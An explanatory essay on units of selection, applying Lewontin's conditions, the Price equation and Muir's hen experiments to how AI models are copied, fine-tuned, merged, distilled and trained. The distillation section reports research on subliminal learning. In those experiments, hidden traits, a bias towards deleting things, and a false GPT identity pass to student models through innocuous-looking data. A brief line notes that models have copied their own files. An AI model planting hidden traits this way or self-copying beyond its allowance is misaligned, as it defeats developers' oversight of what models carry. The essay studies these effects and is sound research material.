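# Units of selection and beneficiaries in the evolution of AI systems

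## What "unit of selection" means

In evolutionary biology, a unit of selection is an entity that plays some part in evolution by natural selection. Genes, organisms, groups of organisms and species are all candidates, and biologists have disagreed about them for decades. The disagreement now extends to artificial intelligence. Developers copy AI systems, modify them, keep some and drop others, which resembles evolution. Whether it is evolution by natural selection depends on what one takes to be under selection. For a language model, the candidates include the file of numbers that produces the model's behaviour, the named product that a company releases, a personality shared by several products, a family of related models, and the company itself. Biologists faced this problem earlier and have a vocabulary for it.

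### Four questions about a herd of deer

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* (2005) starts with a herd of deer in which some run faster than others and escape predators more often. The faster deer leave more offspring on average, their offspring tend to be fast too, and over many generations the herd gets faster. This much is uncontroversial, but "what is the unit of selection here?" has several reasonable answers because it combines several questions. Elisabeth Lloyd, the philosopher of biology who wrote the entry, has been separating these questions since the 1980s and distinguishes four of them.

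An *interactor* is something that meets its environment as a whole, so that its success or failure determines which genes multiply. When a predator hunts deer, the interactor is the individual deer, because the predator catches or misses a whole deer rather than a leg muscle or the herd. A *replicator* is something that passes on its structure more or less intact when it is copied. The genes that make deer fast are replicators, but the deer itself is not, because a fawn is a new mixture of two parents rather than a copy of either.

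Lloyd's third question is which entity bears adaptations, but the word "adaptation" is ambiguous. Biologists sometimes apply it to any trait that spreads through selection. Dark peppered moths, for example, became common in industrial districts because they suited the changed surroundings better, but they had existed all along, and selection only changed the proportions. In Darwin's finches, by contrast, repeated selection reshaped beaks to suit particular seeds, producing forms not found in the ancestral population. Lloyd calls this second sort an engineering adaptation, and the entity that has it the "manifestor" of the adaptation, or more plainly, the *bearer of adaptation*. The deer qualify if selection has slowly rebuilt their legs, heart and lungs, but not if it has merely made the fast ones more numerous.

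That leaves the *beneficiary*, whoever gains from the process in the long run. Richard Dawkins, the biologist who wrote *The Selfish Gene* (1976), answered that replicators gain, because every deer dies and only replicators persist as copies down the generations. He also required a beneficiary to start the chain of causes that leads to its own spread, not merely profit from the outcome. Lloyd reports that she has found nobody who holds another possible view, that the species or the lineage benefits.

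The philosopher Guido Prieto's *Individuality and Selection Redux*, a manuscript under review, follows a newer scheme by Lloyd and Javier Suárez that drops the beneficiary and keeps only three roles: heredity, interaction and adaptation. The omission matters little for deer, but the question of who benefits is harder to drop for AI, because "benefit" there can mean money or better lives as well as more copies.

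One entity often fills several of these roles at once, but showing that it does takes evidence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the most common mistake in the literature is to conclude that a group must have adaptations of its own because it acts as an interactor. A group can die out or multiply as a whole without having any group-level adaptations. The evolutionary theorist John Maynard Smith agreed with Lloyd that much of the confusion came from people using the same terms in different senses, and he did not expect it to end easily.

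### Lewontin's three conditions

When does selection happen at all? The standard answer comes from the geneticist Richard Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, who reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions:

1. Individuals in a population differ from one another (variation).
2. Those that differ in this way survive and reproduce at different rates (differential fitness).
3. Parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations (heredity).

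While all three conditions hold, the population changes. If the third fails, the population can stay the same even though some members do better than others. Lewontin's example is a population in which carriers of two different versions of a gene do best. It can reach an equilibrium where individuals still differ in fitness but parents no longer pass the difference on.

The conditions do not specify a mechanism of inheritance; Lewontin remarked that cultural inheritance would serve as well as genes. They also do not require competition for scarce resources. Two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use are under selection if one divides faster than the other. The variation can come from any source, including random copying errors and deliberate changes.

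Lewontin's three conditions also don't specify who, if anyone, does the selecting. Lewontin described experiments by Sol Spiegelman and colleagues in which strands of RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, multiplied in a test tube with the help of an enzyme. Copying errors produced mutants, and the faster copiers took over. When the mixture contained a substance that interferes with RNA synthesis, ordinary strands took 4.1 minutes to double, while a resistant mutant took 2.0. Without the substance, both doubled every minute. The experimenters chose the mixture but did not pick out the winning strands individually. The three conditions also hold when a dog breeder chooses which dogs to mate. They therefore cover both *breeding*, in which people control which variants reproduce, and *unguided selection*, in which nobody does. So showing that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions would not settle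 whether anyone is in charge of the process.

The conditions are general enough to hold at several levels at once, and selection at one level can oppose selection at another. Lewontin's example is a mutant factor in the mould *Aspergillus* that is inherited outside the chromosomes. Mutant particles multiply faster than normal ones within a cell, but a mould left with only mutant particles dies. Selection among particles therefore favours the mutant, while selection among moulds favours the normal type, and the mixture persists. Someone who considered only the particles would wrongly predict that the mutant takes over.

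Lewontin also acknowledged that in 1970 there were many theories of selection on units other than the individual organism, but almost no direct tests of them.

### Replicators, interactors and reproducers

Lewontin required a single entity to meet all three conditions, but Dawkins divided the role between replicators and vehicles. A replicator is anything that gets copied, with the gene as the model case, and a *vehicle* is the body that houses replicators and works to preserve and spread them. Dawkins also distinguished between kinds of replicators, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Units and Levels of Selection* explains. DNA in a hen's egg is a "germ-line" replicator because it could be the ancestor of an endless line of copies, while DNA in her wing is a dead end. An "active" replicator affects its own chances of being copied, and a "passive" one does not. Dawkins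 expected the world to fill with adaptations that preserve active germ-line replicators.

In 1980, the philosopher David Hull separated two roles that Dawkins had given to replicators, making copies of themselves and influencing their own survival through the bodies they help to build. Hull kept "replicator" for an entity that passes on its structure directly, and introduced "interactor" for the entity that interacts with the environment. An interactor need not be a container for genes, so the term applies more easily to groups and other loose assemblies. On his account, selection is a process in which the success or failure of interactors changes which replicators persist. Hull used a third term, *lineage*, for what evolves, because change builds up along a line of descent rather than in a single gene or organism.

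James Griesemer, another philosopher of biology, thought "replicator" too narrow. When a cell divides, the daughters inherit part of the parent's material as well as a pattern, and they then have to develop. He called an entity that makes more of its kind in this way a *reproducer* and treated replicators as a special case. Others have since loosened the idea. Retroviruses, which pass through an RNA stage and a DNA stage, became the test case because philosophers disagree about whether any matter carries over from one virus to the next. Peter Godfrey-Smith holds that matter need not carry over as long as one can say which entity came from which. Copying a file to a new disk moves no material from the old one, so the file's contents could count as a reproducer only on a view like his, and "replicator" is the safer word for them.

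Prieto describes recent proposals that go further, on which a pattern can recur in each generation without descending from an earlier instance of itself, much as different singers can perform the same song. The idea is contested, but accounting for a personality that turns up in one AI system after another may require something like it.

### The Price equation

Lewontin's conditions say when a population will change. To say by how much, biologists use an equation that George Price, an American working in London, published in 1970. In words: the change in the average value of a trait equals the part due to selection plus the part due to differences between parents and their offspring. In symbols,

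w̄ Δz̄ = Cov(wᵢ, zᵢ) + E(wᵢ Δzᵢ)

Here zᵢ is the trait value of individual i (a deer's speed, say), and wᵢ is its fitness, measured here as the number of offspring it leaves. Δzᵢ is the average trait value of its offspring minus its own. A bar marks an average over the population, so Δz̄ is the change in the average trait from one generation to the next. The covariance, Cov, measures how fitness varies with the trait. It is positive when faster deer leave more offspring and zero when speed makes no difference. E is the average over all parents.

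In a herd of four deer, two run at 10 metres per second and leave one fawn each, and two run at 12 and leave three each. Average speed is 11 and average fitness is 2. Each deer is either 1 above average in both speed and fitness or 1 below average in both, so the covariance is 1. If every fawn runs exactly as fast as its parent (leaving out the second parent for simplicity), the last term is zero and average speed rises by 1 ÷ 2, to 11.5. Counting the fawns gives the same answer, since two at 10 and six at 12 average 11.5.

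Now suppose that the fawns of the fast deer are 0.4 metres per second slower than their parents. The last term becomes the average of 0, 0, −1.2 and −1.2, which is −0.6. Divided by the average fitness of 2, this reduces the gain by 0.3, so the new average is 11.2. If those fawns were two-thirds of a metre per second slower than their parents, there would be no gain, even though selection would be as strong as before.

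The last term covers everything that happens between parent and offspring, including deliberate redesign. That makes the equation convenient for AI, where engineers change a model between versions. But the equation is true of any population by arithmetic, and biologists can't tell from a covariance alone what caused it. Fast deer might leave more fawns because speed saves them from predators, or because well-fed deer are both fast and fertile. Biologists can also apply the equation twice, once among groups and once within them, but they still have to decide which groups matter.

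### Muir's hens

An experiment with chickens shows most clearly how much that decision matters. Hens that share a cage peck one another, sometimes to death, and egg producers commonly trim their beaks to limit the damage. In 1982 William Muir, a geneticist at Purdue University, began breeding better layers by selecting whole cages, rather than taking the obvious approach of keeping the hens that laid best. He housed each sire family, the daughters of one cock, together in a cage, and kept or rejected the whole family according to how the cage performed.

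*Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (Muir, 1996) reported large and fast results. Annual mortality in the shared cages fell from 68% in the second generation to 8.8% in the sixth. Average survival over the year rose from 169 days to 348, and eggs per hen housed rose from 91 to 237. Most of the gain in survival came by the third generation. Such a quick change suggests that selection was mainly acting on variation already present in the flock, as with the moths, although the mortality figures alone are not enough to establish this.

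The control flock in that paper had a mortality of 9.1%, but its hens were unselected and lived one to a cage. Comparing the two figures shows that hens bred by selecting whole cages came to survive together about as well as unselected hens survive alone. It does not show what selecting individual hens would have done.

That comparison came from a separate trial. *Methods to address poultry robustness and welfare issues through breeding*, a later review from Muir's group, describes it. The trial compared three related lines: Muir's birds, the unselected control, and a commercial line from the same original stock that breeders had continued to select for output in single-bird cages. All the birds had untrimmed beaks and full light.

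| Line | How breeders selected it | Mortality at 58 weeks in 12-bird cages |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial | By productivity in single-bird cages | 89% |
| Control | No selection | 54% |
| Muir's line | By family, in shared cages | 20% |

In single-bird cages, the commercial hens laid the most, followed by Muir's and then the control. In 12-bird cages, Muir's hens laid the most. The commercial line had its own breeding history, so one cannot attribute the whole gap between 89% and 20% to the choice of unit. But the control represents the starting point, and the two breeding programmes moved away from it in opposite directions.

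Why would choosing the best hens make a flock worse? Esther Ellen, Rodenburg and colleagues (2014), in *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare*, set out the theory. A hen's genes affect her own performance, and they also affect the performance of everyone she lives with. If A_D is the direct effect on herself and A_S the effect on each cage mate, then in a cage of n birds her total contribution is

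A_D + (n − 1) A_S

An aggressive hen in a cage of twelve might have genes that add 10 eggs to her own count and take 2 from each of her eleven companions. The net effect on the cage is 10 − 22 = −12 eggs. A breeder who looks only at individual records would see the 10 extra eggs and breed from her, while one who looks at cage totals would see the loss. When cage mates are unrelated and the genes that help a hen do enough harm to her neighbours, selecting the best individual layers lowers egg production across the population. Ellen and colleagues cite a flour beetle experiment in which individual selection for larger populations produced smaller ones.

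*Interaction of direct and social genetic effects with feeding regime* summarises an experiment on Japanese quail that is a cleaner test than the hens. Breeders gave two lines of quail limited access to food and selected them for weight at six weeks. In the first line they counted only a bird's direct merit, and in the second they also counted its effect on cage mates. Over 23 rounds of selection, the second line gained about half a gram per hatch. The first gained nothing, and its mortality rose by about a third of a death per hatch. The margins of error were wide, roughly half the size of each effect, but the lines differed in the direction the theory predicts.

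The replicators in all these experiments were genes. The breeders changed whether they selected for the bird's success or the group's, and that was enough to change the kind of animal they got. Group selection of this sort works efficiently only when cage mates are kin, as Muir's were, and some biologists would describe his result as selection among families. Muir chose to select or reject whole cages, so his experiment shows what happens when groups are selected, but not how often groups are selected without a breeder.

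The hens benefited by living longer and the farmer by collecting more eggs, but either benefit can occur without the other. The review warns that hens' new ability to cope with crowding does not justify crowding them further.

### How a language model is made, released and retired

A language model such as OpenAI's GPT-4o consists of a program and a long list of learned numbers, the *weights*, which together determine what the model does. Training typically begins with random weights. The model predicts the next fragment of text in a large body of writing, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the errors. Developers then train it further on example answers and on rewards for good ones. They save many sets of weights along the way, test some of them, and release one as a named *model version*. Some developers keep the weights file private and let customers send requests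 to the model over the internet, while others publish the file for anyone to download. To answer requests, computers load the weights into memory and run them. Each running copy is an *instance*, and a popular version runs as many instances at once, all with the same weights. Conversations do not ordinarily change those weights, although developers may use the text of conversations to train a later version. Shutting down an instance destroys much less than an animal's death does, because the file remains and can start another instance. Retirement usually means that the developer stops running a version for customers. The file may stay in storage for years with no instance running, and if the developer published it, other people can keep running their own copies.

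## What is copied from one AI system to the next

A new AI model can inherit traits from older ones in several ways. Its developers can copy an older model's weights, train those weights further, or average them with another model's. They can also train the new model from scratch on text an older model wrote, on the data the older model was trained on, or with the same code and methods. These routes differ in what is copied, how accurately, and by whom, so "the replicator" in AI may not be one kind of thing.

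### Copying the file

The simplest way to copy an AI system is to copy its weights file. A company's servers load a copy every time they start another instance, and people make one when they download an open model. People trigger these copies, either directly or through software they have set up, but researchers have also shown models copying their own files.

The copy normally matches the original number for number. DNA copying comes close but is never this exact. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, put its raw error rate at about 1 in 100,000 letters. In the cells of animals and plants, proofreading and repair reduce this to one in ten billion or less per generation. Digital copying also has errors, from faulty equipment or stray cosmic rays, but software can detect a damaged file and copy it again.

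Selection requires variation, so it cannot act among perfect copies. If a company runs 10,000 instances of one model version, they all have the same weights. Some will run for longer than others, but not because of any difference in their weights, so the covariance in the Price equation is zero. Selection can act between two versions that are available at the same time, since users can switch from one to the other. That only changes the proportions of the two versions, as with the peppered moths, and it stops once everyone has switched.

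Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, concludes that a model that reproduces only by copying its file cannot evolve. Organisms avoid this problem because they keep mutating. Most mutations that have any effect are harmful, so selection pushes mutation rates down, but chance and the resources that accurate copying requires keep them above zero. Neither limit keeps the error rate above zero when a weights file is copied. New variation in AI therefore has to come from something other than copying mistakes, and at present most of it comes from people deliberately changing models.

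The mildest change is *quantisation*, which means rounding the weights to fewer digits so that the model fits on a smaller computer. The copy's weights therefore differ slightly from the original's.

### Training a copy further

A developer who wants a model for legal work or for Japanese usually makes one by *fine-tuning*. This means copying an existing model (the parent) and training the copy (the child) further on new examples.

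A popular low-cost version, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), shows how close the two can remain. The developer leaves the parent's weights alone and trains a small correction to add to them:

W = W₀ + (α/r) BA

W₀ is one of the parent's tables of weights. B and A are two narrow tables whose product is a correction the same size as W₀. The rank r sets how narrow they are, and α scales the correction. If W₀ has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, it holds 16 million numbers. At rank 8, B and A hold 64,000 in total, and the developer has to train only those.

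A fine-tuned model inherits what its parent learned, whereas a deer that learns a safe route through the forest doesn't pass it on in her genes. Biologists call the inheritance of acquired traits Lamarckian, after the naturalist who proposed it before Darwin. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) models this inheritance as a separate channel in AI populations because it changes how fast a population can adapt when its surroundings change.

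A model made from another model's weights carries evidence of that descent in its own weights. Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, built a test that compares two models' weights and returns a score for common ancestry. They first tried it on small networks whose history they knew. These included descendants that they had fine-tuned, pruned (by setting some weights to zero) or quantised, independent networks of the same design, and networks trained only to imitate the ancestor's outputs. The score separated every true descendant from every unrelated or imitating network. It did the same for language models with about 30 million weights, and it distinguished three real descendants of Meta's LLaMA-2 from seven independently trained models of similar design. The score doesn't show which of two related models came first.

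Researchers can sometimes recover the order of descent without seeing the weights. A model assigns unusually high probability to the examples it trained on, and models fine-tuned from it inherit this tendency. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) uses this effect to rebuild family trees by testing models on the training examples.

### Merging several parents

Merging is the nearest thing AI has to sex. Two people fine-tune the same base model for different purposes, and a third combines the results without training anything. *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (2026) gives a typical recipe. For each parent, take the difference τ between its weights and those of the base model, then mix the two differences in random proportions ω₁ and ω₂:

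θ_child = θ_base + [ω₁/(ω₁ + ω₂)] τ₁ + [ω₂/(ω₁ + ω₂)] τ₂

Suppose a weight is 0.50 in the base model, 0.70 in one parent and 0.40 in the other. An equal mix of the parents' differences from the base, +0.20 and −0.10, gives 0.50 + 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.55, halfway between the parents. A fawn, by contrast, gets each version of a gene whole from one parent or the other. Averaging models often enough erodes the differences in a population, so *Competition and Attraction Improve Model Fusion* (2025), which treats merging as a form of evolution, includes ways of keeping the models diverse.

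Merging two models can produce a new ability. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a search that tried many ways of combining a Japanese language model with one specialised in mathematics. The best result was very good at mathematical reasoning in Japanese, which neither original model could do.

Merging normally requires parent models that share a base model. Two models trained independently can do the same job with their internal parts in a different order, so averaging them mixes unrelated parts. A shared base may be becoming less necessary. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (Li, 2026) reports that medium-sized language models can be merged with almost no loss of performance after both are rearranged so that their parts correspond.

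### The family trees on Hugging Face

Hugging Face is a website where developers publish models for others to download and adapt. In the largest study of descent among AI models so far, *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) collected information on 1.86 million of these models. Uploaders can tag a model, such as a fine-tuned one, with the name of its parent, and the study used these tags to reconstruct family trees. IBM's Granite 3.1 heads a tree of 147 models spanning five generations. It has eighteen direct children, five fine-tuned and thirteen quantised, and only two of them, both fine-tuned, have children of their own. Some trees on the site run to nearly forty generations.

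Laufer and colleagues measured how alike two models were by comparing their tags rather than their weights. The tags describe each model's licence, languages, task and so on. The researchers scored each term higher if it was common in that model's tags and rare elsewhere, then calculated how closely the two models' scores matched. They did this only for fine-tuned models and left out merges, which were much rarer.

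As expected, members of a family resembled one another more than random pairs did. Surprisingly, siblings also resembled each other more than they resembled their parent. Random copying errors would produce the opposite. If a model has ten tags and each of its children changes one at random, each child differs from the parent in one tag, but two siblings usually differ from each other in two. For siblings to resemble each other more, they must change in the same direction from their parent.

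Individual traits also tended to change in particular directions. Licences changed in 15% of about 320,000 parent–child links, and Laufer and colleagues could arrange the twenty most common licences in an order that accounted for 84% of the changes. Licences generally moved from restrictive commercial terms, such as those on Google's Gemma models, to permissive ones, even where the parent's terms may have forbidden the change. Models that listed many languages had children that listed few, usually including English. The stated task changed in 23% of links, broadly from basic text processing to text generation, and from text generation to classification. A parent's description was about twice as long as its child's, and about 30% of derived models had descriptions with wording that indicates they were generated automatically.

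It is unclear how much of this is evolution of the models. Changing a licence tag doesn't change the weights, and software that fills in the same tags for everybody will make sibling models look alike. The trees also miss undeclared relationships. For example, they treat two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen1.5 as separate families.

Laufer and colleagues interpret the drifts as responses to environmental pressures, such as demand for English-language products. That may be right, but a change between parent and child belongs in the last term of the Price equation, not in the covariance, because it would shift the average even if every model had the same number of children. To show selection, one would have to find that English-only or permissively licensed models leave more descendants, which the drift figures don't measure.

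### Distillation

In *distillation*, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student may start from random weights or from an unrelated model. The developer does not need to copy the teacher's weights, so it can be a rival of the teacher's owner. Thakur and Khoury's ancestry test correctly classifies a student trained from random weights as unrelated to its teacher, however well it imitates the teacher.

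The student model acquires only some of the teacher's behaviour. Hintze trained a student on samples from a small Qwen model, and it acquired only part of the teacher's knowledge, although the training took billions of fragments of text and days of computing. Narrow habits are easier to pass on. *When Agents Look the Same* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a Qwen model on 200 recorded runs of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 using software tools made its way of working more like Claude's, by one of the paper's measures.

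The developer chooses the teacher and the examples, but may not know everything that they carry. Cloud and colleagues (2025) found that a student can pick up a trait from data that has no visible connection with it, an effect that they named *subliminal learning*. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure and repeat it:

1. Instruct a teacher model to love cats.
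2. Have it continue sequences of three-digit numbers.
3. Discard every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. Fine-tune a student on the remaining numbers, without the instruction about cats.
5. Ask the student for its favourite animal.

The student sometimes says cats. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably with OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, but for only a few animals with a Qwen model. The effect also appeared when they gave the teacher its preference by fine-tuning rather than by instruction.

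Their explanation depends on teacher and student starting from the same weights. In the simplest case, the teacher is fine-tuned to love cats, which changes its weights by a small amount δ. On any input, the outputs of teacher and student then differ by about Jδ, where J is a table of how much each output responds to each weight. A training step that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by ηJᵀJδ, where η is the step size. The dot product of this change with δ is η|Jδ|², which can't be negative. Matching the teacher's outputs on any inputs, including numbers, therefore moves the student in the teacher's general direction, which includes the love of cats. This guarantee doesn't hold for a student with different starting weights, because its J is different.

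Later experiments support a weaker version of this. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, used small research models that come in matched sets, so that they could vary the starting weights and the training data separately. They counted a success when a student's preference for the target animal exceeded that of every control student, which had trained on numbers from a teacher with no such preference. Their main results for the Pythia family of models, with a comparison between Pythia and the OLMo family, were:

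| Teacher and student | Successful runs | Median rise in preference in those runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia with OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

Having the same starting weights made a large difference here, but it wasn't necessary. Among the OLMo models, pairs with the same training data and different starting weights did slightly better than pairs with the same starting weights and different training data. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between OLMo and Qwen for cats, dogs and tigers.

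Nief and colleagues think the effect is fragile. In their Qwen experiments, it vanished when they trained all the weights instead of a LoRA correction. It also depended on the system prompt. One student model named wolves in about 9% of its answers before training. After training, it did so in about 50% when the system prompt matched the one used in training, and in about 13% when the researchers left it out. Tang and colleagues did get transfer when training all the weights, so "artifact" is probably too strong, but a trait that depends on the system prompt is not robustly inherited.

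Traits with practical consequences can also pass in this way. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026), a teacher was biased towards deleting things. Its students chose deletion 35.5% of the time, compared with 1.2% without the biased teacher, but the rate ranged from 8.8% to 59.8% across three repetitions of the same training. *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026) reports that even a claimed identity can pass between model families. Researchers told a Qwen teacher that it was GPT and removed every mention of the name from its output. A Gemma student trained on 100,000 of these examples then ranked GPT first among possible answers about who it was.

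This copying is much less accurate than DNA replication or file copying. For the theory of selection, it may matter more that traits can be passed on without anyone choosing them. A dog breeder may not know which genes she is selecting, but she can look at the puppies, whereas a developer who checks the training data for signs of a trait will find only numbers.

### Data, code and know-how

A company's next flagship model may inherit none of the last one's weights. The new model is often larger or has a different internal layout, and a table of weights with 4,000 columns doesn't fit into a network that needs 8,000. Engineers can instead start training from random weights. Outsiders usually can't check whether they did, because the weights of closed models are private.

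The old and new models may still have much in common. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, points out that developers who train from scratch reuse successful architectures, datasets and training environments, which shape the new model. He calls this *retention* and argues that selection needs only resemblance between successive versions, not copying in the strict sense. This fits Lewontin's third condition.

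Training data is a file that people can copy perfectly. Its effects are much less repeatable, because two networks that start from different random numbers and are trained on the same text end up with different weights. The data may also include text that earlier models wrote, and training on that text partly distills those models into the new one. Code is equally easy to copy, but engineers edit it constantly. Know-how, such as which experiments failed, is passed on through documents and by people who remember it, and some of it leaves with them when they change jobs.

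In the family trees of models on Hugging Face, the weights are the natural candidate for the replicator. Users copy them whole and then modify them, and the modified version can become a parent in turn. When each flagship model is trained from random numbers, the weights look more like the DNA in a hen's wing, because a company may run thousands of copies of them but no later model descends from any of them.

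In that case, the recipe is what continues. Hintze borrows the mathematician John von Neumann's idea that a self-reproducing machine needs a description of itself, which it uses both as instructions for building its offspring and as something to copy into them. Engineers use a training recipe in both ways. They follow it to produce a set of weights, then carry it over to the next project, though seldom whole. They might keep the dataset and replace the architecture, while a rival might adopt only the architecture. The parts that stay intact from one project to the next, such as a dataset or a training method, are better candidates for replicators than the whole recipe.

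Traits are the most doubtful candidate for a replicator. When a fine-tuned model keeps its parent's manner, the weights explain the resemblance, so there is no need to count the manner as a second replicator. The case for counting a trait is stronger when it passes through distillation into a model with different weights and a different recipe, as the GPT identity did, or when a whole character recurs in one model after another, though even then the trait is copied more like a tune people learn by ear than like a gene.

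### Does tangled descent stop selection?

With this many routes, a model can have weights from one company, behavior from another company's chatbot and a training method from a third. Biologists call inheritance from parent to offspring vertical, transfer between contemporaries horizontal, and transfer from older individuals other than parents oblique. Boudry and Friederich argue that developers share improvements so freely across lineages that descent becomes tangled, and that natural selection "loses traction" as a result. If a good idea reaches everyone within months, no lineage keeps an advantage long enough to benefit from it.

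Bacteria are the obvious test, since horizontal transfer is pervasive among them, as Boudry and Friederich note. A bacterium can pass a small ring of DNA to a neighbour, sometimes one of another species, and the ring may carry a gene for antibiotic resistance. Selection by antibiotics still works very well. When a patient takes the drug, cells with the gene survive, however they acquired it, and cells without it die. Transfer makes the cells' family tree a poor guide to the gene's history, but it doesn't protect cells that lack the gene.

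AI models can have mismatched family trees for the same reason. *TokenPrint* (2026) lists some methods that reconstruct the trees from weights and others that use outputs. The two kinds of method may well give different trees for a Qwen model trained on Claude's answers.

The Price equation shows when the objection holds. Give four model versions the deer's numbers, with a score in place of speed: two score 10 and have one descendant each, and two score 12 and have three each. With purely vertical inheritance the average again rises from 11 to 11.5. Now suppose that only a fifth of each descendant's score comes from its parent, and the rest from the average of all four versions. The descendants score 10.8 or 11.2, and their average is 11.1. Four-fifths of the gain has gone. In general, if a fraction m of inheritance comes from contemporaries at random, the response to selection shrinks to

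(1 − m) Cov(wᵢ, zᵢ) / w̄

So indiscriminate borrowing weakens selection, but developers imitate what is doing well. If each version contributes to the common pool in proportion to its number of descendants, the pool's average is 11.5, and the new models score 11.2 or 11.6, with an average of 11.5. This restores the whole gain, even though four-fifths of inheritance is still horizontal. If everyone copied only the best versions, the average would rise faster than it does under vertical descent.

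In this example, borrowing narrows the gap between high and low scorers from 2 points to 0.4, which leaves less difference between lineages for selection to act on in the next round. This effect is weaker in bacteria because they pass on genes whole. AI developers can adopt a training method intact, but merging blends the parent models and distillation passes on a diluted version of the teacher. Heavy horizontal transfer is therefore a good reason to doubt that selection acts strongly on whole lineages of models, but little reason to doubt that it acts on the methods, data and habits that move between them.

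Boudry and Friederich give some weight to tangling, but more to the fact that intelligent designers, who have no counterpart in bacterial evolution, direct both the changes and the choice of what to keep.

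## What is selected during training

Developers decide what a model should learn and which finished version to release. In between, an algorithm changes the weights many thousands of times, and no engineer inspects the individual changes. Like evolution, this process produces something well suited to its task through a long series of small steps, but the most common training method has no population for selection to act on. In reinforcement learning, however, a single model's behaviours compete with one another, and a few methods keep a real population of models or programs.

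### One set of weights

*Gradient descent* adjusts a model's weights step by step to reduce its errors. The algorithm runs the model on some examples, measures the error, and calculates the *gradient*, a list of how quickly the error would rise or fall as each weight changed. It then moves every weight a short distance in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats the process with new examples. Suppose a weight is 0.50, the error falls at a rate of 3 per unit increase in the weight, and the step size is 0.01. The algorithm changes the weight to 0.53 without also trying 0.47 and discarding it.

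Training a single model does not meet Lewontin's conditions for selection, because there are no varying individuals of which some leave more descendants than others. It does not count as selection under the Price equation either. In a population of one, the covariance between trait and fitness is zero, so the whole change falls into the last term, transmission.

Gradient descent is more like learning within a lifetime than like natural selection. A dog that learns to sit changes without any other dog losing out. Unlike the dog's puppies, though, copies of a model inherit what it learned.

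### Frank's common formula

The evolutionary biologist Steven Frank thinks learning and selection have more in common than this suggests. In *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, Frank (2025) starts by rewriting the covariance, which is the change due to selection, as the slope of relative fitness on the trait multiplied by the variance of the trait. In the herd of four deer, those running at 10 and 12 metres per second had relative fitnesses of 0.5 and 1.5, so relative fitness rose by 0.5 for each extra metre per second. The variance was 1, so average speed increased by 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 metres per second, as before.

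With many traits, the slopes form a list f, and the variances become a table M that also records which traits vary together. Selection then changes the averages by Mf. Gradient descent changes the weights by ηf, where f is the slope of performance and η is the step size. To connect the two, Frank imagines a population whose members become more and more alike. The slope across the population turns into the slope at a single point, which is the gradient. The variance shrinks to nothing, so something else has to set the length of the step. In gradient descent that is η, which the engineer chooses. Frank's general formula has two further terms:

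Δθ = Mf + b + ξ

Here θ stands for the traits or weights. The bias b covers changes such as momentum, in which an algorithm keeps moving partly in the direction of its earlier steps. The noise ξ covers random effects, such as which examples are in a batch. Different choices of M, b and ξ give natural selection, gradient descent and Adam, a common algorithm for training neural networks.

*Direct From Darwin* (2026) uses Frank's approach to derive training algorithms from evolutionary theory. It also describes earlier work in which an evolutionary algorithm, taken from a population-genetics model of mutation, becomes equivalent to gradient descent on random batches in a limiting case.

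None of this makes gradient descent a form of selection. Frank says that his law is a mathematical structure, not an empirical hypothesis. It also covers Newton's method for finding the top of a curve, which nobody regards as evolution. Selection and gradient descent get M from different places. In a herd, M describes deer that exist. If every deer runs at 12 metres per second, the variance is zero and selection cannot make the herd faster, even if a deer running at 13 would do better. Selection also uses up the variation it depends on. In the example, one generation reduces the variance from 1 to 0.75. Gradient descent has neither limit, because the weights can move in any direction that improves performance, even if no model with those weights has ever existed.

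### Behaviours that compete for probability

In reinforcement learning, a model tries out answers to a problem, a grader scores them, and training makes the kinds of answer that scored well more likely. The algorithm usually adjusts one set of weights by following a gradient, but the model's *policy*, the probabilities with which it chooses among possible behaviours, resembles a population. The probabilities add up to 1, so one behaviour can become more likely only if others become less likely.

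Evolutionary game theory, which studies populations whose members play different strategies against each other, describes this kind of competition with the *replicator equation*. Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, compare it with the rules that reinforcement learning uses. The equation is

dpₐ/dt = pₐ (rₐ − r̄)

The left-hand side is the rate of change of pₐ, the share of the population playing strategy a. The payoff to that strategy is rₐ, and r̄ is the average payoff, weighted by the shares. A strategy's share grows when its payoff is above average and shrinks when its payoff is below average. *Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) discusses applying this to a single learner by reading the shares as probabilities. For a language model, pₐ is then the probability of a behaviour and rₐ is its expected reward.

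Suppose a model answers a type of maths problem from memory 90% of the time, for an average reward of 1, and works through it the other 10% of the time, for an average reward of 2. The overall average is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.1. One discrete round of selection multiplies each share by its reward and divides it by the overall average. The share of working through the problem becomes 0.1 × 2 ÷ 1.1, or about 0.18, and the share of answering from memory falls to about 0.82. The odds of working through the problem rather than answering from memory double each round, so three more rounds raise its share to about 0.31, 0.47 and 0.64.

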